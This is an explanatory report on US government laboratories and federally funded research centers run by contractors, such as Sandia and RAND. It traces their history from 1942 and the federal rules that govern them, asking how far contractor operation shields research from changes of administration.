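# Contractor-run government laboratories and research centers as protection against political turnover

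## Government laboratories run by contractors, and what political protection could mean

The United States government pays for much of its scientific research at laboratories and research centers that universities, companies and nonprofit organizations run under contract. The contractors employ the staff and manage the work, while federal agencies supply nearly all the money and, at most of the large laboratories, own the land and buildings. The arrangement grew out of the Second World War and now includes the three laboratories that design nuclear weapons, the one that builds many of NASA's planetary spacecraft, several observatories, and offices of analysts who advise the armed services.

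Scientists at contractor-run laboratories are not civil servants, so a new president cannot manage them like the staff of a government department. The arrangement might therefore protect technical work when political leaders change. Judging whether it does requires knowing who holds which power, since different bodies own the laboratories, employ the scientists, pay for the work and direct it.

### Who owns, employs, pays and directs: the case of Sandia

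Sandia National Laboratories engineers the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. Its main site, in Albuquerque, New Mexico, has 718 buildings, and it has a second large site in Livermore, California. The government owns the main site, apart from some leased space, but a contractor called the operator employs the staff and runs the laboratory. Sandia's operator is National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia (NTESS), a wholly owned subsidiary of the industrial company Honeywell. In fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 through September 2025), 16,320 people worked at Sandia, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *By the Numbers* (2026).

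The Department of Energy sponsors Sandia, which means it is responsible for the center, sets its mission, funds much of its work and reviews it. Within the department, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is in charge of the nuclear stockpile, does this job. Sandia received $5.8 billion in fiscal 2025. NNSA supplied about $3.7 billion of that, nearly all of it for weapons, and other Energy Department offices added $398 million. About $1.6 billion came from outside the department, for work Sandia does for other customers such as the Department of Defense.

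The government directs the laboratories through funding and through officials on site. Two thirds of the president's fiscal 2026 request for Sandia was for nuclear weapons and less than 1% was for the department's science programs, according to *Sandia National Laboratories FY 2026 Congressional Budget Request* (2025), a table by Nuclear Watch New Mexico, an advocacy group critical of the weapons program. Each of the department's research centers also has an on-site field office whose government employees supervise daily operations, according to *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026), a report for the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research staff of Congress.

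These parties are linked by a management and operating contract, the kind the Department of Energy uses to have a contractor run an entire laboratory or plant. NTESS recovers its costs and earns a fee, part of which is fixed and part of which depends on how the government judges its performance. The Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026) lists both kinds of fee for Sandia. The government can replace the operator, as it did in May 2017, when a Lockheed Martin subsidiary lost the contract to run the laboratory. The buildings and the weapons work stayed in place, and most of the workforce stayed on under a new employer.

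### Two labels that people often confuse

Sandia is both a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) facility and a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). In a GOCO, the government owns the facility and a private, nonprofit or university contractor runs it with its own employees. FFRDC is a legal status for research bodies that have a long-term tie to a federal agency, special access to government data, and duties of objectivity and independence under federal purchasing rules. The head of the sponsoring agency approves this status in writing.

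Official publications have blurred the distinction between FFRDCs and government-owned, contractor-operated laboratories (GOCOs). The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2021) described all such centers as GOCOs, and Gallo's 2026 edition of the same report replaced that wording with "contractor-operated." The older description was too narrow, because a center can qualify without government-owned facilities. Criteria from 1967 require the government either to own most or all of the facilities or to fund them through the contract. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, a statistical agency within the National Science Foundation, reproduces these criteria in its notes to the government's official list of centers.

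An FFRDC does not have to be a government laboratory. Parts of RAND, a nonprofit policy research organization with its own headquarters in Santa Monica, California, are FFRDCs, including Project Air Force, which the Air Force sponsors. MITRE, a nonprofit engineering organization, runs six centers for sponsors that include the Defense Department, the Federal Aviation Administration and the agency that administers Medicare. Some contractor-run government sites also fall outside the FFRDC category. At the Pantex Plant in Texas, a contractor's employees assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons on a government site under a management and operating contract, but Pantex is not an FFRDC because the 1967 criteria exclude organizations engaged mainly in production.

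The National Energy Technology Laboratory, which works mostly on fossil fuels, is the only one of the Energy Department's seventeen national laboratories that the department runs with its own federal employees, alongside support contractors. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026) includes the other sixteen but not this one. The laboratory is a useful comparison because it is under the same secretary as the others, but its career staff have civil service protection, the laws that limit how and why the government may hire, discipline or dismiss them.

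| Body | Site | Employer of the staff | GOCO? | FFRDC? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia National Laboratories | Government-owned | NTESS (Honeywell) | Yes | Yes |
| Project Air Force | RAND's own offices | RAND | No | Yes |
| Pantex Plant | Government-owned | A contractor | Yes | No |
| National Energy Technology Laboratory | Government-owned | Department of Energy | No | No |

The difference matters for political protection because it affects what a sponsor can keep after a dispute with the contractor. An administration unhappy with Sandia's operator could bring in another company and keep the laboratory. It could move Project Air Force's contract and mission from RAND to another organization, but it has no claim on RAND's building or staff.

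### How many centers, and how much money

Gallo counted 41 FFRDCs as of February 2026, with 12 sponsoring or co-sponsoring agencies. The Department of Energy sponsors 16, the Department of Defense 10, the National Science Foundation five, Homeland Security three, and Health and Human Services two. Other agencies sponsor the rest, including one center that the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Social Security Administration share. Of the 41, 26 are research and development laboratories, 10 are study and analysis centers, which mainly give advice, and five do systems engineering.

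The contractor-run centers together spent $31.8 billion on research and development in fiscal 2025, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*. Of that, $31.3 billion was federal money, including $18.2 billion from the Energy Department. By comparison, research inside facilities that the government both owns and operates came to $49.1 billion in fiscal 2024, according to a separate survey by the same agency. The contractor-run centers' share of federally funded research and development grew from 5% in fiscal 1953 to 17% in fiscal 2024, according to Gallo.

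Total spending in fiscal year 2025 was roughly steady before inflation, rising 0.34%, but fell by about 2.4% in constant dollars. Spending rose at 27 centers and fell at 14. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology operates for NASA, spent $366 million less than the year before. Because the fiscal year straddled the change from President Biden to President Trump in January 2025, these figures can't isolate the effect of either administration. They do show that the centers are unevenly exposed to cuts, since a laboratory with several funders can seek more from the others when one reduces its support. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' detailed table for that year, *Federally financed R&D expenditures at federally funded research and development centers*, shows that all of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's federal money comes from NASA,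 whereas more than a quarter of Sandia's budget comes from outside its sponsoring department.

### What changes when an administration changes

A new president appoints a secretary of energy, an NNSA administrator, and the heads and deputies of the other sponsoring agencies. None of them becomes a Sandia employee. The operator picks the laboratory's director, although at Energy Department laboratories the department normally has to approve the choice.

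The president also sends Congress a new budget request. Congress decides the appropriations, mostly year by year, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2025) describes. But the request is the starting point, and a laboratory whose programs shrink in it has to plan for the cut before Congress decides. Executive orders work faster. They bind agencies directly and reach a contractor's employees through an agency's instructions to the operator or a new clause in the contract.

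Contract decisions are the fourth channel, which has no equivalent for federal employees. Sandia's recent history shows that the timing of these decisions is only loosely tied to elections. NNSA chose NTESS on December 16, 2016, in the last weeks of the Obama administration, and NTESS took over in May 2017 under Trump. In April 2022, under Biden, NNSA exercised all five of its one-year options at once, extending the contract through April 2027 (National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA announces exercise of terms for Sandia National Laboratories* (2022)). NNSA has since extended the contract by up to ten more years, to April 2037, without seeking competing bids, an extension potentially worth $63.55 billion according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends Sandia Management Contract By Up to 10 Years*.

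So the operator stayed while the White House changed hands twice. This is weak evidence of protection, because presidents of both parties have wanted the nuclear weapons that Sandia works on, and nobody sought a change. Officials who come and go also still set the contract terms. Defense Daily's *NNSA Should Approach Contracting Differently, Pappano Says* reports that Scott Pappano, NNSA's second-ranking official, told a conference he was "absolutely considering contracting differently," though he also called himself a fan of the present contracts.

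### Five things a buffer might protect

Political insulation here means how far a center's staff, funds, research agenda and findings stay unchanged when political leaders would prefer to change them. A center can be well insulated in one respect and barely insulated in another, so it helps to consider separately five things that could be protected.

1. Jobs. A scientist can lose a post because someone in power objects to that scientist, or because the money for a whole program disappears. A rule that stops the first kind of loss may do nothing about the second.
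2. Leadership. Here the test is whether the director and senior managers survive a change of president, and who picks their successors if they do not.
3. Funds, meaning both the total and its division among programs. A laboratory with a level budget can still have lost the program that an administration disliked.
4. The research agenda. Money and agenda can move in opposite directions. Federal spending at FFRDCs has grown a great deal since fiscal 2007, yet on Gallo's figures basic research fell from 38% of it in that year to 21% in fiscal 2024. That drift ran through several administrations and need not have been anyone's political aim. A sharper signal came on December 1, 2025, when the National Renewable Energy Laboratory became the National Laboratory of the Rockies and its operator, the Alliance for Sustainable Energy, became the Alliance for Energy Innovation. "Renewable" and "sustainable"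 went on the same day.
5. Freedom to publish or advise. This covers a climate scientist's paper as well as an analyst's report telling the Air Force that a favored aircraft is a poor buy. For a study center it is close to the whole point, since advice that bends to the sponsor's wishes is worth little to the sponsor.

### The claim of protection and the case against it

The argument that the contractor form protects all this begins with employment. No political appointee employs Sandia's engineers. A civil service hiring freeze does not by its own terms apply to NTESS, and neither does Schedule Policy/Career, the category of career federal posts with weaker protection against dismissal that the Trump administration created in 2025. An official who wants a particular researcher gone has to persuade the operator to act, and the operator may be a university with a reputation to protect. A contract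 can also outlast many administrations. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has worked under the same contract since 1964, Gallo notes, and eleven presidents have served in that time.

Officials have long defended contractor operation of laboratories as a way around federal limits on pay and hiring. In its account of its contracts, the National Nuclear Security Administration argued that a longer term (up to 20 years at Pantex) would help contractors keep key managers, maintain a stable workforce and finish long weapons projects. These reasons concern staffing and schedules, so any protection the same features give scientists from politicians is a side effect that no official has a duty to preserve.

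The opposing claim is that a contract gives political leaders more direct control than employment law does. To dismiss career civil servants, an agency has to follow procedures that the employees can contest. To shrink a contractor-run laboratory, it can fund less work, redirect the work it does fund, lower the operator's performance rating, or let the contract expire. None of these steps requires a case against any individual, and the people who lose their jobs are not parties to the contract. The operator also has a strong incentive to avoid conflict with the agency, which decides whether to extend a contract that can be worth tens of billions of dollars, so it may comply without an explicit order.

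Government statisticians have in effect sided with the second view on the narrower question of who controls the centers. In 2024 the National Science Foundation began counting FFRDCs as part of the government in its survey of federal research funding, where it had previously counted them as outside performers. Pece (2024), in *Reclassification of Federally Funded Research and Development Centers as Federal Intramural Performers*, gave two reasons for the change, which were that the centers depend on federal money and that the missions and needs of federal agencies direct their work. When the foundation asked the centers in 2005, those responsible for 87% of the spending said their research was more like that of federally run laboratories than that of universities or industry. The change was a decision about statistical categories, and centers that count as government-controlled can still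 have a good deal of day-to-day independence. But it is hard to reconcile with the view that the centers are outside the government's reach.

A contract lets political leaders act on an organization and its budget lines, but they cannot easily use it to remove one troublesome physicist or suppress one report unless the operator chooses to pass the pressure down. The structure alone therefore suggests that contractor operation protects individual posts and the director's office most, and funds and the research agenda least. It gives almost no indication of how well publication and advice are protected, because that depends on how much an operator will risk for an unwelcome finding.

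## Wartime contracts and the first research centers, 1942–1983

At the start of the Second World War, nearly all American scientists worked for universities or private companies. The armed forces had laboratories, but these mostly developed and tested equipment, and outside agriculture the federal government paid for very little research. The government suddenly needed radar, better fuses for shells and, before long, an atomic bomb, and it got them by signing contracts with the universities and companies where the scientists already worked.

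Two organizations did most of the contracting. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, a civilian agency under the engineer Vannevar Bush, oversaw about $500 million of research contracts with universities and industry. The Manhattan Project, the Army's program to build the bomb, cost about $2 billion. It set up laboratories at or alongside universities, including one at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that the University of California began running in 1943. Both sums come from *The Rise of Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (Dale and Moy 2000). Dale was an administrator at Sandia, a contractor-run laboratory, so the history is partly an insider's account.

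Federal employment would have made recruiting researchers harder. *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1996), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, explains that limits on salaries and hiring had kept government workers from meeting the military's specialized research needs.

The early contracts paid operators little or nothing beyond their costs. The University of California ran Los Alamos without profit, and the chemical company DuPont took a fee of one dollar for the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington. AT&T charged no fee when it took on Sandia in 1949. *A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development* (1995), by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, calls the company that ran Sandia a not-for-profit "service to the federal government." An operator on these terms had no fee to lose by displeasing officials, and a university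 could survive losing the contract itself.

### Why the Atomic Energy Commission kept the contractors

In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, a new civilian agency, took over the bomb program's laboratories. It had the legal authority to make them federal institutions but chose not to. The Navy had faced the same choice with its wartime group of anti-submarine analysts and had persuaded the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to manage the group. Dale and Moy write that a principal reason in both cases was that most of the scientists did not want to join the civil service or the military. They expected more freedom and better pay from a university or a company. The commission also wanted to avoid disrupting laboratories whose wartime arrangements had worked.

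Operators differed in how much they wanted the job. The University of Chicago thought that running nuclear production plants did not fit its educational mission and asked to leave, so the Monsanto Chemical Company took over its laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The University of California was less reluctant and remained the sole manager of Los Alamos until 2006. Several other universities lobbied to run a new laboratory at Brookhaven, New York, and in July 1946 nine of them formed a consortium that won the contract.

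### Was protection from politics an aim?

An Army Air Forces conference on October 1, 1945, planned the research organization that became RAND. The constraints that the planners accepted, which the Office of Technology Assessment lists, come close to a contemporary statement of motives. The planners needed an existing firm to start the project well, because they doubted that a university would want highly secret work. Civil service salaries and personnel practices would keep them from assembling a talented group inside the government. Scientists would also be hard to recruit for a project that the military ran directly, but none of the listed constraints concerned elections or a change of president.

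The reasons that the Office of Technology Assessment gathered for the centers as a whole include attracting the best scientists, university-like freedom in research, continuity, stable teams from several disciplines, and "independent and unbiased analysis." But this independence was meant to resist pressure from commanders and manufacturers. An officer or federal employee may find it hard to judge equipment that his superior ordered, and a company that sells aircraft has an interest in what the Air Force concludes about aircraft.

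Critics at the time saw the motive as pay. In June 1961 the House Committee on Appropriations called much of this contracting "merely a subterfuge to avoid the restrictions of civil service salary scales." Any protection the laboratories had from politics was a by-product of the search for staff. The study centers were deliberately given some distance from their sponsors to keep their advice honest. Nobody seems to have planned for a hostile administration, perhaps because one party had held the White House since 1933.

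### RAND and the nonprofit centers

The Air Force's new organization began inside the Douglas Aircraft Company. In March 1946 the Air Force gave Douglas a $10 million contract for Project RAND (short for "research and development"), a program to study intercontinental warfare. Personal ties helped, because a son of General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, had married Donald Douglas's daughter. Rival manufacturers were suspicious of the project. Douglas was unhappy too, because it believed the Air Force was denying it other contracts to look fair.

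In 1948 the two sides agreed to move the work to a new nonprofit, the RAND Corporation, with its own board and initial money from the Ford Foundation. Its founders gave it unusual independence from its sponsor, the Air Force. It stayed in Santa Monica, where officers in Washington could not easily interrupt it with routine requests, and its charter let the Ford Foundation, rather than the Air Force, decide where its assets would go if it closed.

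Other sponsors copied the model. The Army set up the Operations Research Office under Johns Hopkins University in 1948. The Institute for Defense Analyses followed in 1956 to help the Office of the Secretary of Defense judge rival weapons. MITRE split off from an MIT laboratory in 1958 to put a national air defense system into operation.

By 1960 the Air Force had created the Aerospace Corporation to oversee its missile and space contractors. The corporation's growth shows how quickly a sponsor could build a center outside the civil service. It had 15 employees after one month and more than 1,700 after six months. Most came from the company TRW, whose laboratory had done the same work until Congress objected that TRW also wanted to sell missile hardware. Aerospace began with less independence than RAND because the Air Force insisted that the corporation's assets return to the government if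 it dissolved.

Some universities could still bargain over terms. When the Navy sought a new manager for the Center for Naval Analyses in 1967, the University of Rochester accepted on the condition that 23% of the budget go to research the center itself chose. Few of the early arrangements directly protected a share of the research agenda in this way.

### Security clearances and the Oppenheimer case

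A private employer could not protect a scientist's access to secrets, because the Atomic Energy Commission decided who held a security clearance in its program. The commission could end a person's weapons work without asking any university to dismiss them.

The best-known case is that of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the first director of Los Alamos. In 1949 he chaired the scientific committee that advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. By 1953 he ran the Institute for Advanced Study, a private research institute in Princeton, New Jersey, and was a consultant to the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission suspended his clearance that December, during President Eisenhower's first year, citing his past Communist associations and his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. After a hearing the following spring, the commissioners voted four to one against restoring it, a day before his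 consulting contract was due to expire.

The institute kept him as its director, so private employment protected his job and salary, but it did not protect his role in government. A physicist at Los Alamos would have lost more, because almost nobody could do weapons work there without a clearance. The government could withdraw clearances from university staff, company staff and civil servants alike, and changing the form of employment would not have weakened that power.

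### Sponsors against their own advisers

The Army's dispute with the Operations Research Office, which Johns Hopkins University ran, tested how far an operator could protect a center's director. The office's researchers wanted to study all aspects of warfare, while the Army mainly wanted help with logistics and supply, and relations stayed poor for years. Around 1960 the Army pressed Johns Hopkins to remove the director, Ellis Johnson, but the university refused.

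The Army and Johns Hopkins agreed to end the contract. In 1961 the Army set up a new nonprofit, the Research Analysis Corporation (RAC), and moved the staff, research program and leases into it. Johnson did not keep his post, and one senior member of the old office joked that RAC stood for "Relax and Cooperate." The other employees kept their salaries and conditions, and only a few resigned.

Johns Hopkins supported the director, as a defender of the contract model would hope, but this only delayed the Army. The staff's jobs were safe because the Army wanted them to go on working, but the director's was not. This is a strong reason to doubt that an operator's support is enough to protect a laboratory's leaders.

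RAND's trouble began with a finding that did not support the Air Force's position on the B-70, a planned bomber. In 1961 RAND's budget was at first cut in half, to $7 million. The money was restored before the defense budget went to Congress, but relations stayed difficult. RAND looked for other customers, including the Office of the Secretary of Defense and later New York City, and the Air Force then complained that this work compromised their confidential relationship. The number of employees on Air Force projects fell from perhaps 900 in 1963 to about 400 in 1973, while RAND's total staff shrank only from 1,100 to about 1,000. Having several customers protected RAND's overall employment more than it protected the Air Force program.

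Sponsors could also put pressure on a center without cutting its funding. Herman Kahn, a prominent RAND strategist, left to found the Hudson Institute in 1961 and said that RAND was becoming a captive of its client. At the Institute for Defense Analyses, some people held posts in both the institute and the government, so it was unclear who was responsible for a finished study. A reform in 1962 ended the dual posts and removed a military review board from the institute's daily work. Many officers objected that they were losing control over the reports, and the Pentagon partly restored that control.

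### The Bell Report

By then the government depended on contractors for work it could not easily judge. The Air Force lacked the engineers to specify a missile system in enough detail for a meaningful competition, or to monitor the winner. GAO had argued that the government should coordinate the missile program and that the Air Force should build its own technical staff. A House committee rejected that advice and preferred a nonprofit, which led to the creation of Aerospace.

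In 1961 President Kennedy asked a committee under his budget director, David Bell, to review research contracting as a whole. Its report of April 30, 1962, usually called the Bell Report, dealt with the research centers only in passing but defended the system they belonged to. The committee concluded that the mixture of public and private bodies should continue because it gave the most room for initiative and competing ideas. It thought that nonprofits, "if strongly led," could offer "a degree of independence, both from Government and from the commercial market." Some twenty years after the first contracts, this was early official support for the idea that a contractor might be useful because it stands apart from the government.

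According to Lofgren (2021), in *Government in-house talent and the Bell Report of 1962*, the committee's condition for relying heavily on contractors was that the government have enough competence of its own. An agency without its own experts cannot tell which work to buy or whether the result is any good, so contractors end up making decisions that belong to officials. The committee wanted control of research programs to stay with officials who answer to the president and Congress.

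The report's remedy was higher federal pay, so that agencies could hire and keep good scientists. Kennedy (1962) urged Congress to reform the pay structure during that session. A subcommittee of the Defense Science Board (1962), which advises the Pentagon, was studying the military's own laboratories and agreed with most of the report. In May and June 1963, a subcommittee of the House Committee on Government Operations (1963) held hearings on how the Defense Department and NASA had responded.

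Bell's condition can weaken a center's political insulation. A sponsor with good engineers of its own is a better customer, but it can also steer the center more closely and overrule it with more confidence. The committee wanted expertise in government so that officials could direct the contractors.

### Congress turns against the centers

Congress began complaining about the centers well before their number peaked. In 1961 the House Committee on Appropriations found Aerospace's salaries excessive, its overhead too high and its planned staff too large, and it capped the corporation's funds. A House inquiry in 1964 and 1965 examined Aerospace's buildings, fees, moving costs and sick leave but did not try to evaluate its technical work. In 1964 Congress also capped the Defense Department's total spending at its centers, effective in 1967. Companies complained that subsidized, untaxed organizations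 were taking their business, and a federal employees' union objected to the loss of government work.

By around 1970 the list of charges had grown. *The Evolution of Federally Funded Research & Development Centers*, written at Sandia by Hruby, Manley and colleagues (2011), reports that critics said Congress had too little control over the centers and that the centers had too much influence on policy, cost more than the alternatives, won research work unfairly and slanted it toward their sponsors. The charge about policy influence implies that the centers were too independent, while the charge about slanted research implies that they were not independent enough.

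The Vietnam War made matters worse. Students protested against secret research on campus, and in August 1970 a bomb attack on the Army Mathematics Center at the University of Wisconsin killed a researcher. Universities and the armed services began to doubt the value of their ties to each other. In 1969 Senator Mike Mansfield won a one-year ban on Defense Department research without a specific military purpose. In 1971 the former RAND analyst Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the war, and the House Committee on Appropriations told the services to begin phasing out their think tanks.

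The usual summary is that the number of centers peaked at 74 in 1969 and then fell by almost half under this pressure. The yearly counts that the Office of Technology Assessment compiled from National Science Foundation lists, which contain some errors, show a more complicated history. The last column of the table is the total minus the other two groups.

| Year | All centers | Defense Department | Atomic Energy Commission and successors | Other agencies |
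|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 66 | 43 | 20 | 3 |
| 1967 | 45 | 20 | 19 | 6 |
| 1969 | 74 | 16 | 20 | 38 |
| 1972 | 66 | 13 | 21 | 32 |
| 1973 | 39 | 11 | 21 | 7 |
| 1978 | 35 | 6 | 20 | 9 |
| 1983 | 34 | 6 | 20 | 8 |

The Defense Department had lost most of its centers before the overall peak. (Dale and Moy put its highest number at 39, not 43, but the pattern is the same.) Civilian agencies account for the jump to 74, most of which occurred between the 1967 and 1968 lists. The government adopted the name FFRDC and a new definition in November 1967, so part of the jump may reflect a change in what officials counted. Civilian agencies also sponsored 25 of the 27 centers that disappeared from the list between 1972 and 1973. The cause is unclear, and the drop is poor evidence of a political purge.

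Centers that lost the status usually stayed open. The Navy withdrew it from the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins but kept giving the laboratory contracts. The Army's centers fared worse. By September 1972 the Army sponsored none, and the Research Analysis Corporation, which it had created to get rid of Ellis Johnson, sold itself to a private company. The Army then formed its own analysis agency, staffed from inside the government.

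Cuts to the remaining centers continued despite expert support. A Defense Science Board task force strongly endorsed the centers in 1976, yet three of the four congressional committees that oversaw their budgets acted against them that year, even as the overall defense budget rose. Sudden reductions late in the budget year had already led to layoffs and made good staff harder to keep. Until 1984 no government-wide policy set out what a sponsor owed its center, and the Office of Technology Assessment wrote that the centers "enjoyed no protection for their special function."

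The nuclear laboratories had the same kind of contract and were almost unaffected. Dale and Moy attribute this to the laboratories' supporters in Congress. Senators with laboratories in their states dominated the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose chairman in 1960, Clinton Anderson, represented New Mexico. When business groups complained that year about unfair competition, the committee dismissed them. It also let the laboratories take on work for other agencies, such as Oak Ridge's research on removing salt from seawater. That helped when the nuclear weapons budget fell by 29% in 1965, and in the mid-1970s a large new energy research program made up much of the loss. Contractors employed the staff at both the Army's centers and Los Alamos, so the difference lay in their patrons and the demand for their work.

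### The weapons laboratories and Carter's test ban

By the late 1970s the weapons laboratories were strong enough to oppose a president. Jimmy Carter wanted a comprehensive test ban, a treaty to end all nuclear test explosions, and his government opened talks with the Soviet Union and Britain in 1977. In June 1978 Harold Agnew, the director of Los Alamos, and Roger Batzel, the director of Livermore, both employees of the University of California, met Carter and argued against the ban, saying that without some testing nobody could vouch for the weapons as they aged.

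That September Carter shortened his proposed ban from five years to three, and the talks eventually ended without a treaty. Agnew later claimed that he and Batzel had changed the president's mind. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff also opposed the ban, and James Schlesinger, the energy secretary responsible for both laboratories, shared the directors' doubts. Because their own sponsor agreed with them, the directors ran much less risk than Johnson had at the Operations Research Office.

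Critics called this lobbying by unelected men at laboratories that stood to lose work under a ban. Hugh DeWitt, a physicist at Livermore, was among those who publicly accused the laboratories of campaigning against a treaty. The directors replied that a president needs frank technical advice, including advice he dislikes. Other experts disputed the advice. In August 1978 Norris Bradbury, Agnew's predecessor at Los Alamos, and the physicists Carson Mark and Richard Garwin wrote to Carter that regular inspection and rebuilding of proven designs could keep the weapons reliable without nuclear tests.

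## The federal rules that define a research center, 1984–2026

In April 1984, the Office of Federal Procurement Policy issued Policy Letter 84-1, the first government-wide policy on research centers. The office is part of the White House budget office and sets purchasing policy for all agencies. In February 1990, as Gallo recounts, the government wrote the letter's principles into section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal contracts.

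The 1967 criteria defined a center largely by measurable requirements. It had to get at least 70% of its money from the federal government, have a yearly budget of at least $500,000, and expect a relationship of about five years or more with its sponsor. It also had to do its research under the government's direction. Section 35.017 describes a special relationship between a center and its sponsor, and sets out how the sponsor creates, uses, reviews and ends the center. It has no funding threshold or minimum budget.

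An operator in dispute with a new administration would look first to this section of the federal rules for protection. But the executive branch wrote the section and can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, as it began to do in 2025.

### Need, access and outside work

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* section, a center exists to meet a special long-term research need that the sponsoring agency's own staff and ordinary contractors cannot meet as effectively. The sponsor must check for alternatives when it creates a center and again at each review. This requirement does little to stop a sponsor that wants to end its sponsorship, because the sponsor decides whether it still has the need.

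The need test can even help officials who want to close a center. In 2016 the Defense Business Board, a panel of business leaders that advises the Pentagon, wrote that companies could now supply most of the technical services that once only the centers offered. Gallo notes that the board also saw good reasons to keep using the centers in many cases, such as their access to companies' confidential information. An administration that wanted to close a center could quote the first point and leave out the second.

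A center also gets more access than an ordinary contractor to government and company data, including trade secrets, and to federal employees, equipment and property. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Federally Funded Research & Development Centers* (1995) explains why the Pentagon needs this arrangement. Officials make the final choice among bids, but the centers help them evaluate the bids and judge companies' performance, and companies would not show their designs to a rival.

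The access clause is less useful to a center in a dispute. It describes the access a center has for its work but gives the operator no way to demand a particular file. The center, however, must disclose its affairs fully to the sponsor.

Because of this access, a center's sponsoring agreement or its sponsor's policies must bar it from competing with private firms for federal work, except in a competition to run a research center. The bar does not extend to the parent organization's other divisions, so RAND can bid for contracts that Project Air Force cannot. The bar makes a center more dependent on its sponsor, since a center that loses funding cannot bid against private firms to replace it.

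A center may still work for other customers if the private sector cannot do the job, but the sponsor decides whether to allow this and for which customers. GAO's *Federal Research* (2008), a study of eight centers under four departments, describes how sponsors used that power. The Energy Department's Office of Science held an in-depth review when a laboratory's outside work rose above 20% of its operating budget. The department limited outside work at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory to about 10%. Sandia's outside work, which also needed approval, grew from $114 million in fiscal 2001 to $270 million in fiscal 2005.

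When RAND's relations with the Air Force deteriorated in the 1960s, work for other customers kept its staff employed. Under the present rules, a center needs its sponsoring agency's consent to protect itself this way by taking on other customers. The Defense Department has a similar status, the University Affiliated Research Center, which 15 centers held in 2026. The universities that run these centers have more freedom to compete for other contracts.

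### What "independence" means

Section 35.017 requires a center to operate in the public interest "with objectivity and independence." Most of the evidence suggests this means the center must be free of outside interests that could bias its work for the sponsor. A scientist might read the phrase more broadly, as a promise that political leaders will leave the center alone, but less of the evidence supports that reading.

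The same sentence of the regulation also requires freedom from organizational conflicts of interest, which arise when an organization's other business could distort its advice or give it an unfair advantage. The definition of a sponsor as the agency that "manages, administers, monitors, funds, and is responsible for the overall use" of a center also supports the narrow reading. The Defense Science Board came close to stating that reading when it listed "independence from interests that may conflict with sponsor interests" among the traits the Pentagon needed.

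All four sponsoring departments in GAO's study approved individual tasks at their centers, and all but Health and Human Services also approved a yearly research plan.

The Pentagon has enforced its research centers' independence from commercial interests. In 2006 the president of the Institute for Defense Analyses was also a director of a company that made missile launchers for the F-22 fighter. Members of Congress questioned his dual role because the institute had prepared the Air Force's business case for buying the fighter under a multiyear contract. He resigned that September, and the Pentagon's inspector general later concluded that his seats on two companies' boards had violated the institute's conflict-of-interest policy. In January 2007 the Pentagon tightened its own conflict-of-interest policy for all its centers.

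Still, the regulation lists independence separately from freedom from conflicts of interest, so the word presumably means more than the narrow reading allows. The Defense Science Board also wrote that the centers try to minimize pressure to conform to their sponsors' institutional positions, and noted that private trustees oversee them instead of government officials. This suggests a second kind of independence, in which the sponsor chooses the question and the center answers it honestly.

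The duty to be objective falls on the center. An analyst who softens a finding to please an official violates that duty, but section 35.017 does not prohibit the official from asking for the change. Under the regulation, the sponsor checks the center's objectivity when the agreement comes up for renewal, so an agency that had applied pressure would also assess whether the center had stayed objective.

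### The sponsoring agreement and the five-year review

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Sponsoring agreements* subsection requires the government to put its relationship with a center in writing when it establishes the center, either in a separate document or in the operating contract. The terms must cover the center's mission, its outside work, its reserves, and what happens to its assets and debts if the relationship ends. The agreement binds both sides, but the sponsor may instead put the required terms in its own policies, which it writes alone.

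A written mission restrains the sponsor, because all work it places with the center must fit the center's purpose, mission, general scope or special competency. To change the basic purpose and mission, the sponsor must follow the same steps as for a new center, which the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 35—Research and Development Contracting* lists. It must show that existing sources can't do the work, publish notice of its plan, inform the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and get the agency head's approval.

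Officials therefore cannot turn a climate research center into a weapons laboratory just by changing its orders. They can still cut funding for its climate program and expand another program if the center's mission covers both. And the person who approves a change of mission is normally a presidential appointee.

The same list requires a sponsor to keep its level of support reasonably continuous, but only in line with the agency's need for the center and the terms of the agreement. A sponsor that decides it needs less from the center can therefore cut its support. The requirement also appears among the conditions for creating or changing a center, which makes it harder to use against an ordinary budget cut.

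An agreement can last at most five years, as can each renewal. The limit binds both parties and can weaken a center's protection from political turnover. If a center's agreement comes up every five years, a renewal date falls within four out of every five presidential terms, so most new administrations will have a chance to end any given center without breaking an agreement early.

The clause does not limit how long a center can last, and the regulation encourages long relationships because continuity attracts good staff. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's 1964 contract is compatible with the rule as long as the sponsor keeps renewing it. In 1995 the Defense Science Board's task force considered replacing the special status of Pentagon centers with ordinary contracts of up to 15 years, but decided that the special relationship was too valuable to risk. An operator with one of those contracts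 would have had a longer formal commitment than an FFRDC gets.

Before extending an agreement, the sponsor must conduct a comprehensive review. It considers whether it still needs the center, whether another source could do the work, how well the center has served it, how well the operator has controlled costs, and whether the center still meets the criteria for its status. The head of the agency then decides whether to continue sponsoring the center.

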